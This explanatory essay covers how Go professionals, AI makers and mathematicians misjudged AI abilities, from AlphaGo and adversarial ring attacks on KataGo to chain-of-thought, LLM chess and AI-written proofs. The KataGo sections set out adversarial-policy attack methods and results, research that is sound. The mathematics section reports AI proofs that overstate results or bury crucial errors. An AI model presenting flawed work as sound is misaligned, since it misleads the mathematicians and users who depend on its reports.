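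The Go professional Myungwan Kim judged AlphaGo by its style. According to SiliconANGLE, he found its play gentle and rather slow, with no fighting, and thought it didn't understand the value of the initiative. Its style reminded him of patient Japanese players, and he wondered whether its training games had come disproportionately from them. He was not optimistic about its chances against Lee.

Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who worked on AlphaGo, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that professionals gave the program a 5 to 10 per cent chance in each game. Those odds correspond to an Elo rating for Lee about 380 to 510 points above AlphaGo's. Lee predicted he would win 5–0.

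The game programmer Jonathan Schaeffer and the Go programmer David Fotland also wrongly expected Lee to win, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. The best public prediction may have come from the forecasting site Good Judgment, which gave AlphaGo slightly better than even odds in February, according to GeekWire.

### Why the moves misled them

The professionals could have judged the October version of AlphaGo perfectly and still been badly wrong about the March match, because the program trained for another five months in between. In DeepMind's own tests, the version that went to Seoul beat the October version more than half the time, even when it gave that version a handicap of three or four stones. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 Elo points, and players conventionally treat a rank as worth one stone. On that rough scale,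 an improvement of two ranks would have been about enough to bring AlphaGo level with Lee.

They may also have underrated the October program because they were counting points, while AlphaGo was trained only to win. Its training gave a score of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. When AlphaGo is ahead, a move that gives up ten points is no worse for it if the win stays equally likely. A professional marks that move as a mistake, which in a human game it usually is. Manning noticed that AlphaGo was not very aggressive as long as it wasn't behind. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the games for him, came close to the explanation. She could see that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but couldn't tell by how much. She doubted that it could match the top professionals, but added that it might become stronger against a stronger opponent.

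This doesn't answer every criticism. In the game that Fan lost from a winning position, AlphaGo seems to have played badly while it was behind, when it needed strong moves to win.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, told an audience in February that Go players did not realise how much AlphaGo had improved. He was right, but his team didn't know how much the improvement would help against Lee. Maddison said that the games against Fan had measured AlphaGo's strength in October, but that the team had no such measurement for March. The team's internal tests gave it confidence, but they mainly compared AlphaGo with earlier versions of itself. A program can learn to beat its predecessor by exploiting that predecessor's particular faults, which may not help against a person. After the match, Google wrote that the result had surprised everyone, including DeepMind.

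Lee changed his forecast before the first game. According to *Go master*, by the Associated Press reporter Youkyung Lee (2016), he attended Google's presentation of how AlphaGo worked and then said that a machine might be able to imitate human intuition, though less sharply. He no longer predicted 5–0 and admitted that he could lose. He had seen no new games between the two forecasts, so the builders' account of the design apparently led him to correct a judgement he had based on play.

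### Reading the win estimate

If AlphaGo had a 10 per cent chance of winning each game, it would have won at least four of five games in only about one in 2,200 matches.

During play, DeepMind's engineers could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, but the commentators could not. Near the end of the first game, the American commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, called the position very close. Hassabis, who was getting reports from the engineers, shook his head, and Lee soon resigned.

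In the fifth game, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 56 per cent at move 26 to over 70 at move 68, 84 at move 90 and 92 at move 144 (Fan, 2016, *Game 5*, a commentary for DeepMind). The commentators, however, kept changing their minds about who was ahead, and Redmond still found it hard to say afterwards (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

On move 58 of that game, AlphaGo made an exchange that let one of its groups die, which looked like a terrible blunder. Fan checked the data and found that the estimate had barely changed. The dead stones became useful almost at once, because an attack at the bottom of the board that would have failed earlier now worked. Fan still thought AlphaGo had missed a chance to finish the game. But he also thought the capture had made Lee overconfident and led him to play safe at move 79, when he should have pushed out into the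 centre.

An engineer who could read the estimate knew more about the position than a top professional who couldn't. But the estimate came from the same networks and search that chose the moves, so when they evaluated a position wrongly, the engineers were misled too.

### Moves 37 and 78

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, a move professionals would not normally consider. Fan called it strange but beautiful. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and AlphaGo won the game.

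AlphaGo could choose a move that its policy network considered so unlikely because of how its search divides its attention. For each legal move, it keeps the average result of the lines it has examined so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It adds a bonus, which in the version that played Fan was

5 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulated lines from the position and n is the number that began with this move. Each new line follows the move with the highest total.

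Suppose a move enters the search with a probability of 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 lines, its bonus is only 0.05, so the search probably hasn't tried it. After a million lines, the bonus is 0.5, and the search probably has. If the first results are good, their average keeps the search returning to the move, and the low probability the policy network assigned to it stops mattering. Maddison described this as the search overwhelming a bias towards human-like moves.

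So the makers could explain how AlphaGo came to play move 37, but they could not judge from the low probability whether the move was good. Later programs provide some independent support that it was. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a stronger program, would make one exchange first and then play the same move.

In the fourth game, Lee was White and losing when he wedged his 78th move between two black stones. Google put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000 too. The search uses the same rule for an opponent's replies, so AlphaGo had probably examined very little of what might follow. That explains at most part of the failure, because AlphaGo could study the position normally once the stone was on the board, and it still answered badly. According to the match report *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, Hassabis posted during the game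 that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but registered it only by move 87. For about eight moves, anyone who relied on the win estimate believed that AlphaGo was doing well.

The commentators were not sure either, and they hesitated to call these moves mistakes because they had already seen several baffling moves turn out well that week. Redmond considered move 78, Lee Sedol's wedge, brilliant, and other professionals called it "God's Touch". But in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion that apetresc (2016) started, one player reported that Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. The wedge apparently succeeded because AlphaGo misjudged it.

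The engineers had trouble finding the cause. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for the fault. Maddison said soon afterwards that it was hard to work out which weakness had lost the game. Silver later called persistent holes in AlphaGo's evaluation "delusions", according to an interview in Communications of the ACM. The team had fixed the one that lost this game by June, according to Wikipedia's account of a talk by team member Aja Huang.

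After Lee's win exposed a weakness that DeepMind had missed, the company admitted in a statement printed by beSUCCESS that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". Janjevic (2016) reported in *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* that Lee said he had discovered weaknesses in the program. He could not exploit them again two days later in the last game, for which he had asked to play Black, although he had won as White.

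### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs use it for practice and analysis. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing games against it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

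The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A Go game ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without removing them, and the rules KataGo used then gave it no points for that territory. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

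They then trained another adversary against the corrected KataGo, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and it found a much more serious flaw. The adversary places a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe, while the empty points beside it run out. The adversary fills the last one and captures the whole ring, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

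This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. More search helps because a deep enough search reaches the capture itself. A shallower search relies on a network that scores the ring as safe.

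The adversary is otherwise a terrible Go player, and most amateurs can beat it. When the team put it on a public Go server for a month, novices there beat it too.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else was running on the same server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat virtually any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs.

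The automated search found the weakness, but it took a Go expert to see how general it was. The adversary did much worse against two superhuman programs it had not trained on, winning only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Human players beat both because they understood the adversary's strategy and could adapt it.

### Why one rating can't describe this

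Elo ratings give each player a single number, so the gaps between players have to add up. The adversary's 97.3 per cent score against KataGo puts it about 620 points higher. If KataGo beats an amateur 99 per cent of the time, KataGo is about 800 points above the amateur. The adversary should then be about 1,420 points above the amateur, who should win only about one game in 3,500 against it but in fact usually wins.

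No set of ratings can fix this, because the results are non-transitive, meaning they form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers had argued that such loops become rare in games like Go as players get stronger, and Wang and colleagues had some reason to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. A rating still predicts well how KataGo will do against opponents similar to those it has already played, but not against an otherwise weak opponent whose play exploits a specific flaw.

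The same problem limited what DeepMind could learn from its internal tests in 2016. The rise in AlphaGo's rating did mostly reflect real strength, as Lee discovered, but DeepMind could not have known how much until the program played a different opponent.

### Why nobody had noticed

Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before, despite about three years of heavy use of KataGo. The developer probably missed the error because KataGo trained by playing itself. Its opponent also rated the ring as safe, so it was unlikely to attack it. Every internal measure of progress could keep improving while the error remained.

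Strong players were unlikely to find the ring attack because they normally test a program by playing as well as they can, and the attack begins with moves that a good player would reject. Professionals who use KataGo to check their own play have even less reason to try such moves.

Outsiders found the flaw, but their method seems to have mattered more than their being outsiders. They succeeded because they could query the network as often as they liked and because they rewarded their program only for beating KataGo. Wu could have done the same, and he confirmed the flaw once he knew about it. Wang and colleagues report that, at around the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a private copy of AlphaZero and beat it in 65 per cent of games when it searched 800 positions per move.

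Looking inside the network helped researchers locate the flaw, but only once they knew to look for rings. They compared a ring with a nearly identical position in which one stone broke the circle. The network's activity differed sharply in a few places at layer 26, with no comparable difference in earlier layers.

### The repairs

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games in positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat a new KataGo network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing rings.

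Wu kept adding examples as players found new versions of the ring, until these examples made up a few tenths of a per cent of training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked two later networks. One of their adversaries found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so a builder reading the design would have had good reason to think KataGo was safe from such a trick. In February 2024, Wu added positions from these attacks to the training too, but the researchers trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 network with a larger, longer ring.

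| KataGo network | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Original ring | 32 | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
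| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |

Wu's repairs made the attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary most of the time. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 positions per move, again with a ring. The team also built a Go program around a different type of network to test whether KataGo's architecture caused the weakness, and ring attacks beat that program too. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play.

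To a human player, these rings differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, but KataGo's networks seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning what the kinds have in common. A developer who knew that KataGo had trained on ring positions would have had good reason to think the problem was solved, and so would a player who had watched it beat the original adversary.

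## How have users found abilities in language models that the makers had not reported?

Since 2020, users have several times got a language model to do something that its maker had said it did badly or had not mentioned. A language model accepts any text, so its makers can try only a tiny share of what people will type into it. Users of KataGo, which takes only Go moves, could surprise its developer only by playing Go in an unusual way.

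### Arithmetic in a text adventure

OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). To test the model's arithmetic, the researchers gave it some solved examples followed by a new problem, and accepted only exact answers. On 2,000 random problems of each kind, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions, but only 29.2 per cent of two-digit multiplications. Without solved examples, it got 19.8 per cent of the multiplications right.

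Two months later, players of AI Dungeon found a way round this. AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story a player types, and its "Dragon" version ran on GPT-3. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was testing GPT-3 that summer, reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that the model failed most simple multiplication problems when players asked for the answer directly, but could solve them if the player set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

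*The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's summary of an April 2026 Atlantic article, traces the discovery to players on the message board 4chan. One of them reasoned that because the model had learned from human language, people had to talk to it like a person to get a sensible answer. The players shared individual conversations, so their posts show that the trick could work but not how often it did.

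OpenAI's researchers had come close to the same idea. They saw that GPT-3's wrong answers often failed to carry a 1, which suggested that it was attempting the calculation and getting a step wrong. But their arithmetic tests did not have the model write out the steps.

### Why writing the steps helps

To answer 37 × 48 at once, a model must produce the first digit of 1,776 before writing any of the steps. If it writes out the steps, it can start with 37 × 40 = 1,480, then 37 × 8 = 296, then add the two. Each step is easier than the original problem, and the model can use the earlier results because they are now part of the text it is continuing.

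Gwern suspects that GPT-3 had no working memory for intermediate results other than the steps it wrote out. He suggests that it did not write out steps unasked because people rarely show their working in the texts it was trained on.

Small gains on each step add up quickly. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, it gets the whole problem right with probability P^n. For five steps,

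0.90^5 ≈ 0.59 and 0.99^5 ≈ 0.95.

A model that fails two problems in five then fails only one in twenty. This estimate is rough because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

The technique got its present name, chain-of-thought prompting, from researchers at Google. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight solved examples that included the reasoning and placed them before each new problem. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, compared with examples that gave only the answers. (PaLM was Google's own model.)

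Wei and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gain. To check whether the model only needed to produce more text before answering, they had it write a row of dots instead of reasoning, and it did no better than with ordinary prompting. To check whether the worked examples only reminded the model of relevant knowledge, they had it write the reasoning after the answer, which didn't help either. Writing only an equation first helped with problems of one or two steps but did little for GSM8K. The gain seems to come from intermediate results that the model can build on. They left open whether the network was really "reasoning".

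The players' trick did not help models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. Anyone who had tried it on a small model would have concluded that it was useless.

Written steps still make a large difference to what models can do. In a 2026 paper listed in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* on Gwern's website, Woodruff and colleagues estimate that frontier models solve about half of three-minute problems without written steps.

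### Who found it first

The players were about eighteen months ahead of Wei and colleagues. In September 2020, computer enthusiast Zach Robertson also presented a way to "amplify" GPT-3 by splitting problems into steps, according to Lara Translate. Gwern considers the later academic papers rediscoveries.

The players deserve credit only for a narrow finding. Ling and colleagues had already trained a model to solve word problems through steps in ordinary language in 2017, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. The players seem to have been among the first to get such steps from a general-purpose model without training it further. Wei and colleagues measured the effect, compared models and tested why it worked, which the players had not done. Google's researchers were builders when they tested PaLM, but they were outside users of GPT-3, like the players.

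### A website from a tweet

OpenAI may have known about the trick without publishing it. There is better evidence that the company was unaware of a different ability. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI vice president of research who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei said that OpenAI had found some unexpected abilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. The company learned that the model could also make websites in JavaScript only after releasing it, from a user's tweet.

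The user may have been Sharif Shameem. Gwern writes that Shameem asked GPT-3 in plain English for web page elements, such as five buttons with random colours and numbers. GPT-3's code often worked or needed only small repairs.

Amodei was speaking from memory, but he had little reason to invent a story in which the research team missed something. He concluded that the maker of a model has to "deploy it to a million people" to find some of its abilities, and he worried that a company could unknowingly build a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

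### A language model that plays chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of replying to messages. Slatton (2023) reported on 18 September that the model played chess at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. It beat Stockfish at a setting rated about 1700 and lost respectably at one rated about 2000.

Slatton had previously announced that GPT-4 could not play chess. Even with long instructions, descriptions of the board and chain-of-thought prompting, it had lost badly to a program that looked only one half-move ahead. The new model needed none of this help. When Slatton gave it the first lines of a game record, formatted like a grandmaster game in a database, it continued with good moves.

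Other users soon tested the model on a larger scale. One, whose results appear in Slatton's thread, ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7 per cent of the model's 8,000 moves were legal. Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* found the same rate across 439 games against Stockfish, but 16 per cent of those games contained an illegal move. As with the arithmetic steps, a small error rate adds up over a long sequence. A game had about 52 moves, so an error rate of 0.3 per cent per move gives about 0.16 illegal moves per game.

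Most of these illegal moves were effectively resignations rather than mistakes about chess. In 49 of the 70 games, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, nearly always while playing Black. Acher checked 48 of these positions with Stockfish, and White was clearly winning in 44. Only eight of the 70 illegal moves were attempts to move a piece against the rules.

Acher put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1750, give or take 50, close to the 1755 that Ruoss and colleagues found on Lichess. When illegal moves counted as losses, its rating was 1696 and GPT-4's was only 1305. By the Elo formula, GPT-4 would score about one point in ten games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4 rated lower even though Acher corrected its notation for pawn promotions and did not do so for the other model.

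### The same position with a different past

Ordinary games can't show whether a model is trying to win or imitating people who were. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Nicholas Carlini (2023) devised tests for which the two explanations predict different results. He began with several thousand Lichess puzzles, each from a real game. The model received the moves of that game and passed only if it found every move of the solution. It solved one puzzle rated 2600 by using its queen to capture a piece defended by a pawn. It had either "seen" or guessed that the pawn could not recapture without allowing checkmate. But it missed an obvious pawn move in a puzzle that Carlini considered trivial.

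Carlini then used a computer program to construct other games, legal but absurd, that reached exactly the same positions. The language model was only about half as successful after these absurd games, whereas an ordinary chess engine would choose its move from the current position, regardless of the earlier moves.

Carlini offered two explanations. The model might have treated the strange moves as a sign that the players were weak, and continued as weak players would. Or the strange moves might have made it lose track of the pieces.

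Acher's games give some reason to prefer the first explanation. In 73 of them, the model took over after ten random opening moves, and it made an illegal move in only two of those. If it had lost track of the pieces, it should have made more illegal moves. But Acher's random openings were probably less confusing than Carlini's invented games, so the second explanation could still account for part of the drop.

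The model's reply to a joke opening also suggests imitation. In the Bongcloud, White moves a pawn and then brings out the king, which is a terrible idea in a serious game. Black should develop pieces normally, but the model brought out its own king, one of the worst replies available. Carlini guesses that people who face the Bongcloud are usually playing for fun and copy it, as Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did.

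An expert who had played only serious games against this model might have thought it was a club player trying to win. More accurately, it produced likely continuations of chess games, which were usually good moves. This does not rule out look-ahead inside the network, since predicting a strong player's move may require some calculation.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI already knew about the ability. Boris Power, who worked there, had answered a question about chess on Twitter by writing that the Elo was around 1800 and that he didn't think anything had been published. The post's identifying number dates it to 11 August 2023, more than five weeks before Slatton's discovery. Slatton knew of the claim but took it to be about GPT-4, and believed it only after seeing the new model play.

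In December 2023, OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* disclosed in an appendix that GPT-4's training data included chess games, written as lists of moves, and that OpenAI had kept only games by players rated 1800 or higher. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct probably learned from similar data. Its own chess rating is close to that cut-off, but this may be a coincidence, because 1800 was the minimum and the games still contained their players' mistakes.

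Someone at OpenAI had therefore chosen strong chess games for training, and someone there had an accurate idea of the result. Users discovered the ability only in the sense that they found it without being told. They still contributed hundreds of games, a way to bring the ability out and evidence of when it failed, none of which OpenAI had published.

Knowing about the training data would have saved them a lot of trouble. They could have guessed from it that the model would play best when continuing a list of moves, that it would play worse when the moves looked unlike those of strong players, and that it might answer a joke as people do. But they could not have learned from the data alone how strongly the model played.

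GPT-4's poor results remained puzzling, since it had learned from chess games too. Slatton and Acher both suspected that training it for chat had damaged its play. A year later, a blogger called Dynomight got a newer chat model, GPT-4o, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that the two most helpful changes were including three examples of a game record with a good reply and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own.

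GPT-4o already had the ability but had not shown it. The same was probably true of GPT-4, so the failures that Slatton, Carlini and Acher recorded most likely showed what it did by default rather than what it could do.

### What a success and a failure prove

A success proves that the model has the ability, while a failure shows only that this method of elicitation failed. Because capability means the best result anyone has obtained, a new test can raise the estimate but never lower it. Gwern wrote that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", and Wei and colleagues later concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what language models can do.

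A model's score can depend heavily on how it is prompted. Gwern mentions that GPT-3 did worse than chance in OpenAI's paper on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but scored above 70 per cent with better prompts. Wei and colleagues cite a result in which just reordering the examples in the prompt changed GPT-3's score on another test from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent.

A prompting method can fail even when the general idea behind it is right. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), researchers trained GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, to split numbers into digits before adding or subtracting. The trained model did very well on four- and five-digit problems, which GPT-3 mostly failed. But when the researchers showed GPT-3 the same procedure in a prompt, it did worse than OpenAI had reported.

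Failures are still evidence, and how much depends on the method. Suppose that someone thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and tries a prompt that would reveal the ability 80 per cent of the time if it were there. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If a model is as likely as not to have an ability, and a prompt would reveal that ability only 20 per cent of the time, then after one failed test there is still a 44 per cent chance that the model has it. Trying several prompts helps less than it seems to if they all share the same fault. Slatton's seemingly thorough tests of GPT-4 surrounded the game with instructions and descriptions. One reply in the thread advised staying "close to a pure list of moves" instead.

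### When a success is misleading

The rule about successes also needs care, because a correct answer does not always come from the ability that a tester has in mind.

The model may have memorised the answer. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit problems in its tests and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain those scores, although the search covered only two ways of writing each problem. Memorisation is harder to rule out for two-digit multiplication, which has at most 10,000 different problems. It can't explain much of the chess, because most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before.

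A partly correct answer can mislead in a similar way. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024), two models from Meta confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392, which is 232,064. The researchers doubted that the models had multiplied the two numbers, since rounding to 600 × 400 would give the same first digit.

A success may also be lucky. If a model answers correctly one time in ten and a user tries it 20 times, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. A screenshot of that answer does not show the other attempts. Gwern disclosed that he read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one good enough to publish, but only three to five of GPT-3's. Those counts are much better evidence of the improvement than the chosen poems are.

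Finally, a model's success may depend partly on help from the prompt. In one test, Wei and colleagues had models join the last letters of the words in a name. PaLM solved nearly all of these, but the researchers called it a toy task because the examples contained the complete method and the model only had to repeat it with new letters. PaLM could sometimes apply the method to names longer than any in the examples, which was more impressive. The AI Dungeon players helped in a different way, since a player who knows some arithmetic can steer a character away from a wrong step without noticing.

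### Recent surprises and how makers test for them

The argument over chess resumed in 2025, when a post went viral about GPT losing to a chess cartridge for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. GPT played much worse than Power's figure of 1800 would suggest. *playing chess with gpt*, a web page written in response, argues that nobody should expect a language model to keep track of the board across many turns. It offers a program that gives the model the current position before each move, and the model then proposes legal, moderately good moves.

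The Atari game therefore shows how badly the model could play under one set of conditions, but is weak evidence of its capability. The response is also overstated. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had kept track of the board through games averaging 50 moves, using only the list of moves. And when a program stores the position for the model, the result measures the model and the program together.

Users continue to report unexpected strengths. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2026 article in which the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that AI could identify her from only 150 words of her writing. Piper has published a great deal, so the same test might fail for someone who has published less. As with chess, the maker may have known about the ability before a user wrote about it.

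Makers have responded partly by building users' discoveries into their models. According to Gwern, by 2023 makers were routinely training models on text that worked through problems step by step, so users no longer had to invent a character to get a model to write out the steps.

They can also search for hidden abilities by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on a specific task. If the score rises sharply after a small amount of training, the model probably had most of the ability already. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used chess puzzles to study this. It compared models from the GPT-4 family before and after fine-tuning on easy puzzles. The fine-tuned models solved more puzzles overall, but no more of those rated 2000 or higher.

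Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness to prompting, because enough of it can teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. It can also hide an ability. When OpenAI's researchers trained large models on the answers of much weaker ones, some of the large models solved fewer puzzles than they had with no extra training.

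## How well do mathematicians judge what AI can do?

Mathematicians have an agreed way to judge whether a proof is valid, whereas chess and Go professionals had none for settling whether a strange move was deep. A proof is valid if every step follows from the steps before it, and anyone with enough skill and patience can check that.

Mathematicians have checked AI results well when they had enough time. They have been less reliable at judging whether a result is original, and bad at forecasting what AI will do next. The laboratories' own staff have made mistakes at all three tasks too.

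### Solutions that already existed

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. As The Decoder reports, GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

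Nobody doubted that the proofs were correct; the dispute was about where they came from. Their source matters for judging strategic depth because a system that finds a long proof in a journal has not planned it. OpenAI's staff had misread a label on Bloom's list of problems, and Bloom, who wrote the label, could correct them at once. But he had not known of the solutions either, so GPT-5 had searched the literature on these problems more successfully than he had.

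Amateurs soon made the same mistake as Weil. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price thought they had solved problem 333 with a language model. Barreto posted the proof on Christmas morning, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

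No search can fully confirm a claim of originality, though one old paper is enough to refute it. A new solution may also rely on old ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. They write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

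The experts had less trouble judging the AI's work on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed Erdős's conjecture about the answer. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Nine mathematicians assessed the result in a companion paper. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. The problem's fame probably helped, because the experts knew what people had already tried.

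### Six proofs, then five

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof to test AI on problems whose solutions it could not look up. In February 2026, they published ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) from their own research, and withheld their proofs for about a week while anyone could try to prove them.

At the end of the week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to five, because First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced the company that its proof of problem 2 was wrong.

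Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems. But Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts still disagreed about one of them after the other five had been settled. Outsiders had been able to show OpenAI its mistake, but they could not agree on this solution, so a score of five was as defensible as six.

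*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares two versions of Aletheia's work on problem 7, one valid and one invalid. The invalid version contains two proofs. The first has a hidden fatal error, and the second depends on the first. Both versions also rely on a convention that specialists in this area accept but that is false in general. A careful reader from another field could therefore reject the invalid version because of the convention and never find the real error.

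Mathematicians often save time by trusting the parts of a proof that any competent author would get right. This habit fails with AI proofs, which can contain mistakes in those parts. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, said that some of AI's mistakes were ones no human who understood the words would make. Scientific American reports that the models also overstate published results or bury a crucial error in a tedious calculation. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the models "not very honest".

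Early impressions of the round underestimated the outside entries. On the day the answers came out, Scientific American reported that these entries seemed to do little better than the public models the organisers had tried, which had solved two problems. Its later article said OpenAI and Google had together solved up to eight problems, at least in part. Pachocki's count was one too high, but it was closer than that first impression.

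But the score reflected the work of OpenAI's staff as well as its model. The staff sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They also asked the model to clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

### Thirty referees

The organisers ran every system themselves in the second round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help, using only publicly available models. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call such models many times and have them check and improve their answers.

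In June 2026, 30 specialists met at Harvard to grade the proofs and received modest research funding in return. Two or three of them read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Errors counted as minor if the graders would trust a competent mathematician to fix them without anyone checking the result. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

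| System | Proofs that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

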